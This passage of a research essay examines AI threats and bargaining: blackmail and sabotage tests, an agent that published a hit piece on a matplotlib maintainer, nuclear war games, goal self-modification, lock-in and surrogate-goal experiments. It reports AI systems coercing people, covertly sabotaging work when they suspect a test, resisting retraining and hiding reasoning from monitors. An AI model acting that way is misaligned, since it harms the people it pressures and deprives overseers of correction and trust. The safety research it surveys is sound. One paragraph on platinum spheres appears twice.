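A model that controls the machinery needs threats less, because it can achieve its goal without anyone's agreement. A fall in blackmail could therefore mean that models behave better, or that they now have more direct methods. Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models, so their results cannot show how common blackmail or direct action is.

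### An agent that attacked a critic

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case of an AI agent putting pressure on a person dates from February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, closed the request. Shambaugh said this was routine, in an account quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every submission.

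The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. But it was not a threat by the definition used here, because the agent attacked him without first saying what it would do if he refused. The post might still have worked like a threat on other maintainers, who could now expect the same treatment if they rejected the agent's code.

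It is also hard to say whose behaviour this was. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". He had switched between several AI models while it ran, which makes it difficult to blame any one of them. AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) lists the case with the word "allegedly". One incident cannot establish how often deployed agents do such things, but it shows that an agent with a publishing account needs no unusual powers to harm someone who stands in its way.

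### Unwise commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether models would make commitments that they or others might later regret. Its tests concern *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however they would have bargained without the change. Two AIs might, for example, agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An AI that had already committed itself to fighting could not make that agreement.

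DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* lists the mistakes that the Center wants to look for. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, perhaps because a user asked for one. It might misunderstand what the alternatives are, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also make a high-stakes decision without gathering relevant information, despite having the time and tools. That last mistake resembles what happens in a commitment race, but a model that hurries when nobody is competing with it is careless, because it lacks the reason to hurry that an agent in a race has.

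The Center has posted a brief report on its first tests, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). A companion guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, covers the next steps and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. The researchers are now looking for clear examples of such mistakes, starting with simple chats, so the work is not designed to estimate how often a model would bind itself unwisely in practice. DiGiovanni thinks unambiguous mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and he is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones.

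He also reports that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even with plenty of background material. This informal impression is slight evidence against the view that any AI able to make dangerous commitments would also work out how to avoid them. A model may become very good at writing software or following instructions before it becomes good at an obscure branch of game theory.

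### Spite

Researchers know even less about whether models are spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a second research programme on malicious traits in language models, including spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It studies these as parts of *personas*, or bundles of traits that tend to appear together. If training that encourages one such trait also brings out the others, a developer could make a model more spiteful without intending to. The Center's publications from the first half of 2026 are mostly about how to control which traits spread this way. It has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

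The behaviour described so far gives only indirect evidence about whether current AI systems pursue harm for its own sake. In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear weapons as a means of winning, with no sign that destruction was itself a goal. The post attacking Shambaugh looks more like spite, because it came after his refusal and could not by itself reverse it. But the post may have been an attempt to change his mind, or an imitation of the many angry posts that people write in similar situations.

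A more direct test would remove any strategic reason to cause harm. Suppose a model can either give itself and a stranger 10 points each, or take 9 points and leave the stranger with none, and the two will never interact again. A model that reliably chose the second option would be giving up 1 point to make the stranger lose 10. It might do so only to finish with more points than the stranger, so researchers would also need to test cases in which it was already far ahead or far behind.

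### Acting a part

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models playing roles, and some of the scenarios were meant to be dramatic. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The scenario includes both a secret affair and a planned shutdown, which makes blackmail a predictable way for the story to continue. The 96 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an email assistant in real use would blackmail its employer.

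Even if a model is only acting out a story, the recipient gets a real threat if the model is connected to a real email account. It matters more whether models behave differently when it is clear that the stakes are real. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation.

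The nuclear games have a similar weakness, since the models lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. But people who play war games lose nothing either, so it is useful to compare the models with them. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This suggests that the artificial setting does not fully explain the models' aggression, although the models in that study are now old.

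Role-play is better at revealing a disposition than at ruling one out. If a model blackmails someone in a simulation, we know that it can and that some circumstances lead it to do so. A model that never blackmails anyone in the tests may have lost the disposition, but it may also have recognised that it was being tested, or not met the circumstances that would lead it to blackmail.

### When the other side is also an AI

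The blackmail test involves one model and a fictional person who never answers. It may show whether a model is willing to make a threat, but bargaining also depends on how the other side responds. In Payne's games, the same model could behave very differently against a different opponent. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, the conflict reached a nuclear attack on a military base when GPT-5.2 faced Claude, and threats against cities when Claude faced Gemini.

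Reliable threats did not make peace more likely. Two copies of Claude, which each assessed the other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Each result comes from a single game, and a repeat might turn out differently. The results are still a reason not to assume, from testing each model alone, that two well-behaved models will be safe together or that two aggressive ones will deter each other.

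Models in these games also could not bind themselves to carry out a threat, or inspect an opponent to find out whether it was bluffing. Those abilities are what make the theory of commitment races most worrying. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents, and eventually to settings such as Payne's simulation. Delegation could come closer to a real commitment, because an agent might give its delegate instructions that neither could later change.

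## How could a disposition towards threats become permanent?

A lasting threat disposition is a policy of making threats that an agent keeps applying to new opponents. The policy can last without a binding commitment if the agent never finds a reason to change it. A single binding commitment may be irreversible but short-lived. Suppose an AI gives a delegate unchangeable instructions to wipe a rival's data centre unless the rival pays by Friday. By Saturday, the rival has paid or the data are gone, and the instructions have no further use.

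Powerful agents might also lose a remedy for conflict (*lock-out*). This could happen while they are at peace, and would matter only if they later fought. Finally, an early choice can make a later outcome more likely without making it certain (*path dependence*). For example, a developer whose first bargaining agents bargain hard may keep building on them because starting again is expensive, but it would still have that option.

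*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes a feature of the future as locked in once the range of ways it might plausibly turn out has become much smaller. The paper avoids defining lock-in by what people or AIs are able to change, because it is hard to judge whether an agent built to dislike a change is able to make it. For example, an AI might be able to delete its desire for revenge but never do so.

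Permanence is hard for any policy to achieve, because even a small yearly chance of change adds up over time. A disposition with a 1 percent chance of changing each year has about a 50 percent chance of being gone within 69 years. It would have a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly chance of changing were about one in 1.4 million.

### An AI that rewrites its own goals

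A capable AI is usually expected to protect its goals. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally keep its old goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that bargaining creates an exception, because an AI that changes its goals can change how others behave. The paper builds on a suggestion by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an AI might add to its goals a desire for revenge even at a loss to itself, and show this to its opponents.

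In the earlier threat model, a binding threat gains the threatener 4 on average if 60 percent of targets yield. The threatener can bind itself by adopting a dislike of backing down that outweighs its loss of 5 from following through. Adopting this dislike therefore serves its old goals.

Miller and colleagues think an AI will usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its current goals, cares how other agents treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would not make the change. The need for observable goals may also be hard to meet. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda considers advanced AI systems unlikely to have easily identifiable goals, so they would have to reveal their goals through their actions. The agenda also asks whether AIs that are becoming harder to understand will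 want to make commitments while others can still read them. If they made commitments then, being hard to understand could later prevent them from proving that they had given up a threat.

Once an AI has made itself dislike backing down, it judges any further change by its new goals. Removing the dislike would lead it to back down in future, which it now dislikes. It therefore has the same reason to preserve its interest in revenge that it had to preserve its interest in paperclips.

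How long the new goal lasts depends on how the AI writes it. If it covers only one threat, it stops mattering when that threat is over. The original AI would prefer a goal that expires, as long as targets found it equally convincing. Miller and colleagues point out that others will suspect a trick, such as a hidden virus that later restores the old goals, and will trust the change less if it looks easy to reverse. But the target of a single threat only has to believe that the change will last past the deadline. An AI that expects to meet many unknown opponents has more reason to adopt a general, lasting preference for carrying out its threats.

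An AI might try to protect itself with a clause that allows further changes to its goals only if they also serve its original ones. Miller and colleagues illustrate why with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless both adopt its values. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth it, so they agree, and the first AI ends up working against paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. The clause would have prevented this, but it would not help remove a taste for revenge that the AI had already adopted, because the removal would have to serve both the old and the new goals, and it would not serve the new ones.

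Targets face similar pressure. An AI that gave itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail would have the same protection as Schwarz's proud agent. But it would need to define blackmail, and any mistake in the definition would become part of its values. Miller and colleagues mention that it is difficult to rule out blackmail while still allowing the AI to bribe some enemies into an alliance. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that cannot bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from a flexible partner. Two such agents will get nothing, and if the preference applies to all their negotiations, this will happen every time they meet.

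Refusing to modify itself could also put an AI at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world in which anyone can cast a spell that forces the caster to tell the truth. People would distrust those who declined to cast it. Similarly, if an AI could make its threats binding but hadn't, rivals might assume it was bluffing.

In the harshest setting considered, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, do not coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each would replace nearly all its original goals with whichever ones best influenced the others. The survivors might all end up with the same goals, or with a stable mixture of aggressive and passive ones. Suppose two passive agents split 10 units of a resource, an aggressive agent takes all 10 from a passive one, and two aggressive agents lose 5 each. Aggressive agents do better than passive ones when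 fewer than half the agents are aggressive, and worse when more than half are. The population therefore settles at half aggressive, and a quarter of random meetings end in a fight.

Here the disposition persists even though no agent is bound to keep it and individual agents may often change. Removing some of the aggressive agents would only make aggression more profitable for the others. Ending it would require changing the competition itself, for example through an authority that punished aggression.

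### Instructions for a successor

An AI could make a threat binding without altering its own mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that deploys a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. Verifying the subagent's commitment may be easier than proving what a complicated system values, because rivals only have to check the instructions and confirm that the subagent will follow them. The subagent must also control enough resources to carry out the threat, and its creator must be unable or unwilling to call it off.

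A subagent's instructions lapse when its task ends, unless it passes them on to a replacement. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving a policy in those instructions, only 37 percent of such policies survive 100 handovers. If the chance is 99.99 percent, 99 percent of them survive.

Copying the instructions accurately is the easy part of making a disposition permanent. Suppose an AI stores three copies and uses the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent one in a thousand chance of damage, the chance that two or more are damaged is about three in a million. More copies make an error even rarer, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters.

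Preserving what the instructions mean is harder than preserving their wording. An order to punish anyone who cheats may have to cover technologies and opponents that its author never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole AI mind that understands the original purpose. When a difficult case arose, an institution could restart that mind from its original state, describe the case to several copies in different ways, and compare their answers. Copies that had changed less could supervise AIs that had learned a lot on the job. An institution that still feared a shift in its values could refuse to study philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new kinds of case arose.

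These precautions would work as well for a vengeful policy as for a humane one. But they are elaborate, and an AI that made a threat to win one dispute would have little reason to take them.

### What developers pass on

A disposition could also outlast the system that first had it, even if no AI intended this. Developers use existing models to help produce new ones, and the existing models can influence the new ones in ways nobody asked for.

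In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make another model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however much of this material it received, although the same method implanted the other unintuitive beliefs he tried. Lundqvist calls his evidence highly anecdotal, and the clause had nothing to do with threats, but the case shows how one model's preference, or just a habit of phrasing, can get into another model's training. Lundqvist found the clause, but a developer with millions of documents might miss a similar one.

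Developers may also preserve a disposition on purpose. They might train a model to resist changes to its values so that thieves or saboteurs cannot corrupt it. If the model already tends to carry out threats, that training will protect the tendency as well.

This route makes the disposition permanent only if developers fail to notice it, or decline to fix it, until they can no longer retrain the systems that have it. Developers can currently often fix problems they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained for and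 to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

Those problems all had public benchmarks. It would be much harder to build one that tests how an AI would treat an equally powerful rival that had just refused its demand.

### Attitudes that reflection may not correct

The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, holds that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. If so, even a very thoughtful AI might not find and correct a bad approach to threats by itself. Future AIs' willingness to use remedies for conflict could then depend on what earlier AIs or people happened to believe, even if nobody had locked those beliefs in.

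An agent could play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, because its choice cannot affect its copy's. It gets 0 and calculates that cooperating would have given it −1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do cooperates, gets 1, and calculates that if it had defected, both would have got 0. Neither sees a mistake in its own result, because each evaluates the result with the same decision theory it used to choose. Experience therefore doesn't correct the theory in the way that observing the weather eventually corrects a false belief about the weather.

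Self-modification doesn't necessarily remove the difference between an agent that starts with causal decision theory and one that starts with functional decision theory, even if both keep improving themselves indefinitely. Suppose the causal agent considers rewriting itself to refuse all threats. Threateners who inspect it after the rewrite will leave it alone, so refusing them makes sense. But nothing it does now can change the decision of threateners who studied it last year and have already committed to their threats. It will therefore rewrite itself to refuse later threateners and keep yielding to earlier ones, whereas an agent that started with functional decision theory might refuse both.

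Training can set that starting point by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on versions of the game above. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. If half the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

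After 70 rounds of this, what Kimi learned from a simple game had also changed its answers to abstract philosophical questions. It was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers switched from the evidence-based view to the causal one, and only two switched the other way.

The new attitude was not very deep, however. When the researchers asked Kimi whether it was irrational to cooperate in such a game, it said yes in none of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong, a web forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommended irrational behaviour in the game, the trained model still never said yes. The researchers also think that developers are very unlikely to train real products on games like this, and that later training might easily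 reverse the effect. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers, so models from competing developers can also arrive at the same view.

This is good evidence that training can change an AI's attitude to decision theory, but it doesn't show whether the attitude would last. Reflection would be most likely to change it while the AI is still unsure which theory is right and willing to listen to arguments from outside the theory it favors. An AI that had already rewritten itself around one theory might no longer be unsure or willing to listen.

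### A winner that keeps its policy

If an AI, or a coalition of AIs and people, defeats all its rivals with the help of threats, it may see no reason to change a policy that worked. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a victor could keep almost any policy for a very long time. Past regimes have fallen to foreign invasion, the death of their leaders, new technologies that favoured other values, or revolts by their own supporters. A dominant institution staffed by loyal AIs would have no foreign rivals, its staff would not age, and it would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a competing power.

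They think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and are especially confident of this if it accepts complete stagnation on Earth. They think it is more likely than not that it could last a trillion years, and that alien civilisations are the most likely interruption. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the institution would not need to align superhuman AI. With no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods to make its AI loyal. It could also secure itself for a few decades at first, then extend that period.

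Even if lock-in is feasible, Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they could not later change. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the blog's argument that this century could shape the very long run, and calls the blog's main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it cannot rule out every source of drift, such as an AI whose values shift as it learns.

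A more basic difficulty is that the strongest argument for permanence applies best to a world where great powers have already stopped threatening each other. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel has elsewhere described lock-in in terms of a single highest decision-maker whose values never change. Such a ruler has nobody of comparable strength to threaten. It might keep its disposition to make threats for a million years and hardly ever use it, except against its own subjects or an alien civilisation.

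A more dangerous case would be a lasting division of power. Finnveden and colleagues give an example of lock-in in which many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, after which global coordination is impossible. Each group could take its policy on threats with it and meet the others much later. But each would have to preserve that policy without the advantages of uncontested dominance, and a group that kept losing resources in pointless fights might not last.

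If society has some chance each year of settling into a stable state, it will eventually do so, and the long-run outcome depends on which state it reaches first. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose the yearly chance is one in 10,000 for a stable order full of threats and three in 10,000 for a peaceful one. Society would then have a one in four chance of ending up in the order full of threats, however long it takes to settle.

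### Losing the incentive or the means

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda distinguishes two ways AIs could lose a remedy. In *incentive lock-out*, they can still use it, but at least one of them no longer has a reason to. In *implementation lock-out*, an AI cannot use it even if everyone would benefit.

Suppose two AIs have the software to make a safe Pareto improvement by simulating a war instead of fighting it. The first would demand half of a resource if refusal meant a real war, but 70 percent if it meant only a simulation. The second foresees the higher demand and stays out of the agreement. It would regain its incentive to agree if the first could convincingly promise to keep its demand at half. But if the first has bound itself to demand more whenever conflict would do less damage, that incentive may be permanently lost.

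In the Center's example of implementation lock-out, sensible developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. Nobody is left to approve a change, so the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats. Animals or digital minds might still suffer from the threats that follow.

The Center suggests an exception for cases in which the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot possibly consult people. It believes this would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge both conditions unchecked. An AI that wanted more freedom could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, or cut off communication with people itself. The original rule would also stop the AI from giving itself the taste for revenge that Miller and colleagues describe,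 so a good exception would have to allow surrogate goals while still ruling out that change.

Less drastic choices can also narrow the options. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda mentions decisions about which parts of an AI are transparent to its counterparts. If engineers never make an AI's bargaining policy readable, its counterparts may not believe that it has adopted a remedy. Engineers could redesign the AI later, so this is path dependence at first. It becomes lock-out only when nobody is able or willing to redesign it.

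The Center expects that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that this is not certain enough, given how much suffering a large conflict could cause.

### Could the disposition still be undone?

Even a threatener that has changed its own values will often accept a payment to drop its threat. Suppose it dislikes backing down as much as losing *P*, and it would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. After a refusal, it will accept any payment above *P* − 5 to back down. If *P* is 8, a little over 3 is enough, and the target would much rather pay that than lose 100.

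A threatener that foresees this will make itself more stubborn, since a target that can settle for 3 has no reason to pay the original 10. It needs a *P* of at least 15 to hold out for 10. But as long as *P* is below 105, there is still a payment that both sides prefer to the threat being carried out. Renegotiation fails only if the threatener has made itself much more stubborn than it needed to be, or if the target has bound itself to pay nothing. Agents that bind themselves before they know whom they will face are the most likely to make these mistakes. Buying off one threat also leaves the disposition to make threats in place, and may reward it.

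Finnveden and colleagues think the technology that makes lock-in possible also offers a more lasting solution. Groups that disagree could jointly build AIs whose goals represent a compromise and give them the power to enforce it. If such an arrangement came first, it could make peace permanent.

Reflection would end some dispositions towards threats but not others. An AI that makes threats purely as a means to other ends will stop when it learns that most targets refuse, but one that has come to value following through for its own sake can carry on despite knowing this. Finnveden and colleagues allow that very different institutions might converge on similar behaviour if they all thought hard enough about ethics, but an institution could prevent this convergence by refusing to think about ethics.

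The behaviour of current systems is another reason to doubt that a disposition towards threats would become permanent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If developers struggle to give a model a consistent character on purpose, a model is less likely to acquire a consistent policy on threats by accident and apply it everywhere for a very long time.

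Some training does affect behaviour in situations it did not cover. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A small open model improved in areas outside the training and became harder to corrupt with hostile role-play instructions. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training examples were too poor for them or because newer models had less room to improve. The advice training that Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude also affected its behaviour in very different situations. Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, first teaching a model the content of its written principles improves how it generalises from later alignment training. A disposition acquired early might therefore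 influence what a model learns from attempts to correct it.

Narrow training limits the spread of corrections as much as the spread of bad habits. A model might stop making threats in every situation its developers test and still make them in a negotiation unlike any of those. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter machines encounter environments less and less like those in which they learned their values. A conflict between powerful AIs would be such an environment, and by then retraining might no longer be possible.

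Developers may also find it harder to confirm that a disposition is gone. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can plan a threat without writing out the plan, its developers will have to look for the plan in the model's internal activity.

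## Can a threat be redirected so that carrying it out harms no one?

If developers cannot stop AI systems from making threats, they may still be able to change what the systems threaten to do. In the earlier threat model, the threatener gains 10 if the target gives in. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, losing 5 and harming the target by 100. When 60 percent of targets give in, the threatener's expected gain is 4 per threat and the expected harm is 40.

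Suppose the target's owner now makes the target care as much about the threatener burning 5 units of its own money as about the original harm. The threatener can then demand 10 units and threaten to burn 5 if the target refuses. The target gives in as often as before, so the threatener still expects to gain 4, and the target still pays 6 on average. But when the target refuses, the threatener only burns its own money, so the expected harm falls from 40 to zero.

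A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten something harmless instead of what the owner cares about. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Unlike a policy of refusing threats, it can work even if it deters no one from making threats.

### The platinum sphere

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first account a year later. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead.

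The goal is deliberately odd so that it doesn't distract Alice from her other goals. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so she can ignore them until someone threatens to make one. The goal must also be separate from what she already cares about. If she chose "prevent murder", a death threat would target both the new goal and her existing ones. She should also dislike large spheres more than small ones. Otherwise, Bob might add a death threat to the sphere when he wants to make a bigger threat.

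Someone might still make a sphere as a prank, or Alice might spend money guarding the world's platinum. Baumann's solution is a dormant goal, which makes Alice object to a sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat. But she would then have to recognise threats, which is difficult because they can look like trade.

Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate outcome that would be good by the agent's original values, such as the threatener giving $5 to a hospital instead of burning it. Carrying out the threat would then help people, but Baumann considers this version especially brittle. The owner would gain from each refusal, giving them even more reason to interfere with how the agent responds.

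### What would make a threatener switch?

If Bob thinks Alice's concern about platinum spheres is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that convincing Bob conflicts with keeping Alice from being distracted by spheres. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. Alice visibly avoids death every day but does nothing about spheres, so Bob has little evidence that she minds them. She could convince him by spending money on preventing spheres, but she wanted to avoid that waste.

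Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. Alice visibly avoids death every day, but she does nothing about platinum spheres, so Bob has little evidence that she minds them. She could convince him by spending money to prevent spheres, but she wanted to avoid that waste.

AI systems may have better ways to prove what they care about. A threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target or examine its internal workings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists abilities that AIs might develop, including training that gives an AI a surrogate goal and tools that let others verify its commitments. Announcing the goal before adopting it would help. Once Alice really fears the sphere, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling Bob invites the threat.

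The target must also give in to the surrogate threat, here a threat to burn money, often enough that the threatener prefers to make it. Suppose the threatener demands 10 and loses 5 by carrying out either threat. If the target gives in to harmful threats 60 percent of the time and to money-burning threats 50 percent of the time, the threatener expects 4 from a harmful threat and 2.5 from a money-burning one, so it makes the harmful threat. If the target gives in to money-burning threats 70 percent of the time, the threatener expects 5.5 from them and switches, but the target then pays 7 on average instead of 6.

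Finally, carrying out the surrogate threat must take no more of the threatener's resources than carrying out the harmful one. If both take the same amount, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. If burning only 4 would influence the target just as much, the threatener's expected payoff rises from 4 to 4.4, which gives it a small reason to switch to the surrogate.

Making the surrogate much cheaper to carry out than the harmful threat would be a mistake, because it could encourage threats that nobody would otherwise make. In the earlier example, the harmful threat was unprofitable because the threatener would lose another 20 to retaliation. If the target takes the burning of 5 as seriously as the harm, and nobody retaliates against people who burn their own money, the threatener expects to gain 4 and starts making threats. The target then loses 6 per threat, and the surrogate has prevented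 no harm. To keep the threatener's incentives the same, the surrogate would have to require burning 25.

Baumann calls a surrogate that neither encourages nor discourages threats *threatener-neutral*. He warns against surrogates that make threats less profitable, because threateners might punish an agent for adopting one, and would target what it originally cared about. But neutrality is hard to maintain, since threatening either the surrogate or the original goal can become easier or harder. For instance, new mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap. He therefore suggests a surrogate that adapts so that threatening it stays about as difficult as threatening the original goal.

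### Conceding without caring

An agent only has to give in to surrogate threats as often as it would to comparable harmful ones, even if it doesn't dislike the surrogate outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition *concession equivalence*. For any demand, the target must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener *r* times as much to carry out. If *r* is 1.25, the target treats a threat to burn 4 units like a harmful threat that would cost 5 units to carry out. Setting *r* slightly above 1 rewards the threatener for switching to surrogate threats, and a larger value can compensate it for the risk that the target's policy is not what it seems.

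This requirement avoids some of the side effects of a new goal. An agent that hated the burning of money might campaign against artists who burn banknotes, while one that only had a policy about threats would leave them alone. But the policy is harder to sustain. Once someone threatens to burn money, an agent that doesn't care about the money loses 10 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so it must commit to the policy in a way the threatener can verify.

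### Would an AI keep a goal that invites threats?

An agent that really cares about its surrogate goal has a different reason to abandon it. In the model, the target now regards the burning of 5 units as a loss of 100. By its new values, it still expects to lose 46 per threat, counting its payments and the threats carried out. Only its owner, who doesn't mind the burning, is better off. The target might therefore want to delete the surrogate goal, or protect it with a second surrogate.

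Yudkowsky raised this problem after independently considering a similar idea. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. Suppose an AI maximises *V*, an exact description of everything people value. An error that flipped one sign could make it maximise −*V* instead, which would bring about the worst possible world. *V* also identifies the worst outcome that an extortionist could threaten.

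One possible solution is to add a term to the AI's utility function that makes it regard a piece of paper with a meaningless code on it as the worst possible thing. If the function's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to write the code. Yudkowsky thinks this fails because the AI would realise that the code is likely to appear only because the AI objects to it, and so would leave the objection out of its successor. He considers using an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting the goal would not prevent it. The AI would have to care just enough about this event to make a small effort to stop it. If it cared more, it would neglect everything else.

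Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. He concedes that blocking all further goal changes might prevent useful ones. An updateless agent may not need to change its goals, because it can adopt a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously and follow that policy when a threat comes. Whether a real AI would stick to such a policy is an empirical question, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule it out.

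Yudkowsky prefers to keep a complete account of human values out of early AIs, particularly the parts about what people dread more than death. People who label examples for the AI could give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse. The AI would then have no reason to concede more to avoid torture than to avoid death, and it would not seek out torture if an accident flipped the sign of its goals. But a threatener could still learn what people dread from other sources and threaten them directly. It would also be hard to keep this information from language models, because they learn from so much human writing. A model can have the information, though, without having goals that refer to it.

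### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

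The aim was to make a model respond to the threat of burning money exactly as it had responded to the ordinary threat. The researchers compared four methods:

- *Prompting* explains surrogate goals to the model, tells it to adopt one, and gives examples to help it recognise surrogate threats.
- *Three-step scaffolding* uses separate conversations. The model first decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat, then responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation.
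- *Three-step scaffolding with a trained translator* gives the model extra training in the rewriting step.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model on example responses until it treats the two kinds of threat alike.

Separate conversations matter because a model may be less inclined to give in if earlier steps in the same conversation show that the threat is harmless. In the final step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, its response must match its usual one.

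For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to reply to the surrogate threat with the same reasoning it had written about an ordinary threat. This worked surprisingly well, even though the reasoning never mentioned surrogate goals. Training on the model's own responses worked better than training on responses from the more powerful GPT-4.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured success by comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. A model that went from 60 percent to 50 percent in every scenario would score 0.01, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. They normally collected 20 answers per scenario, so two identical models that each gave in half the time would score 0.025 on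 average by chance alone. The researchers corrected for this, which is why some of their estimates are slightly below zero.

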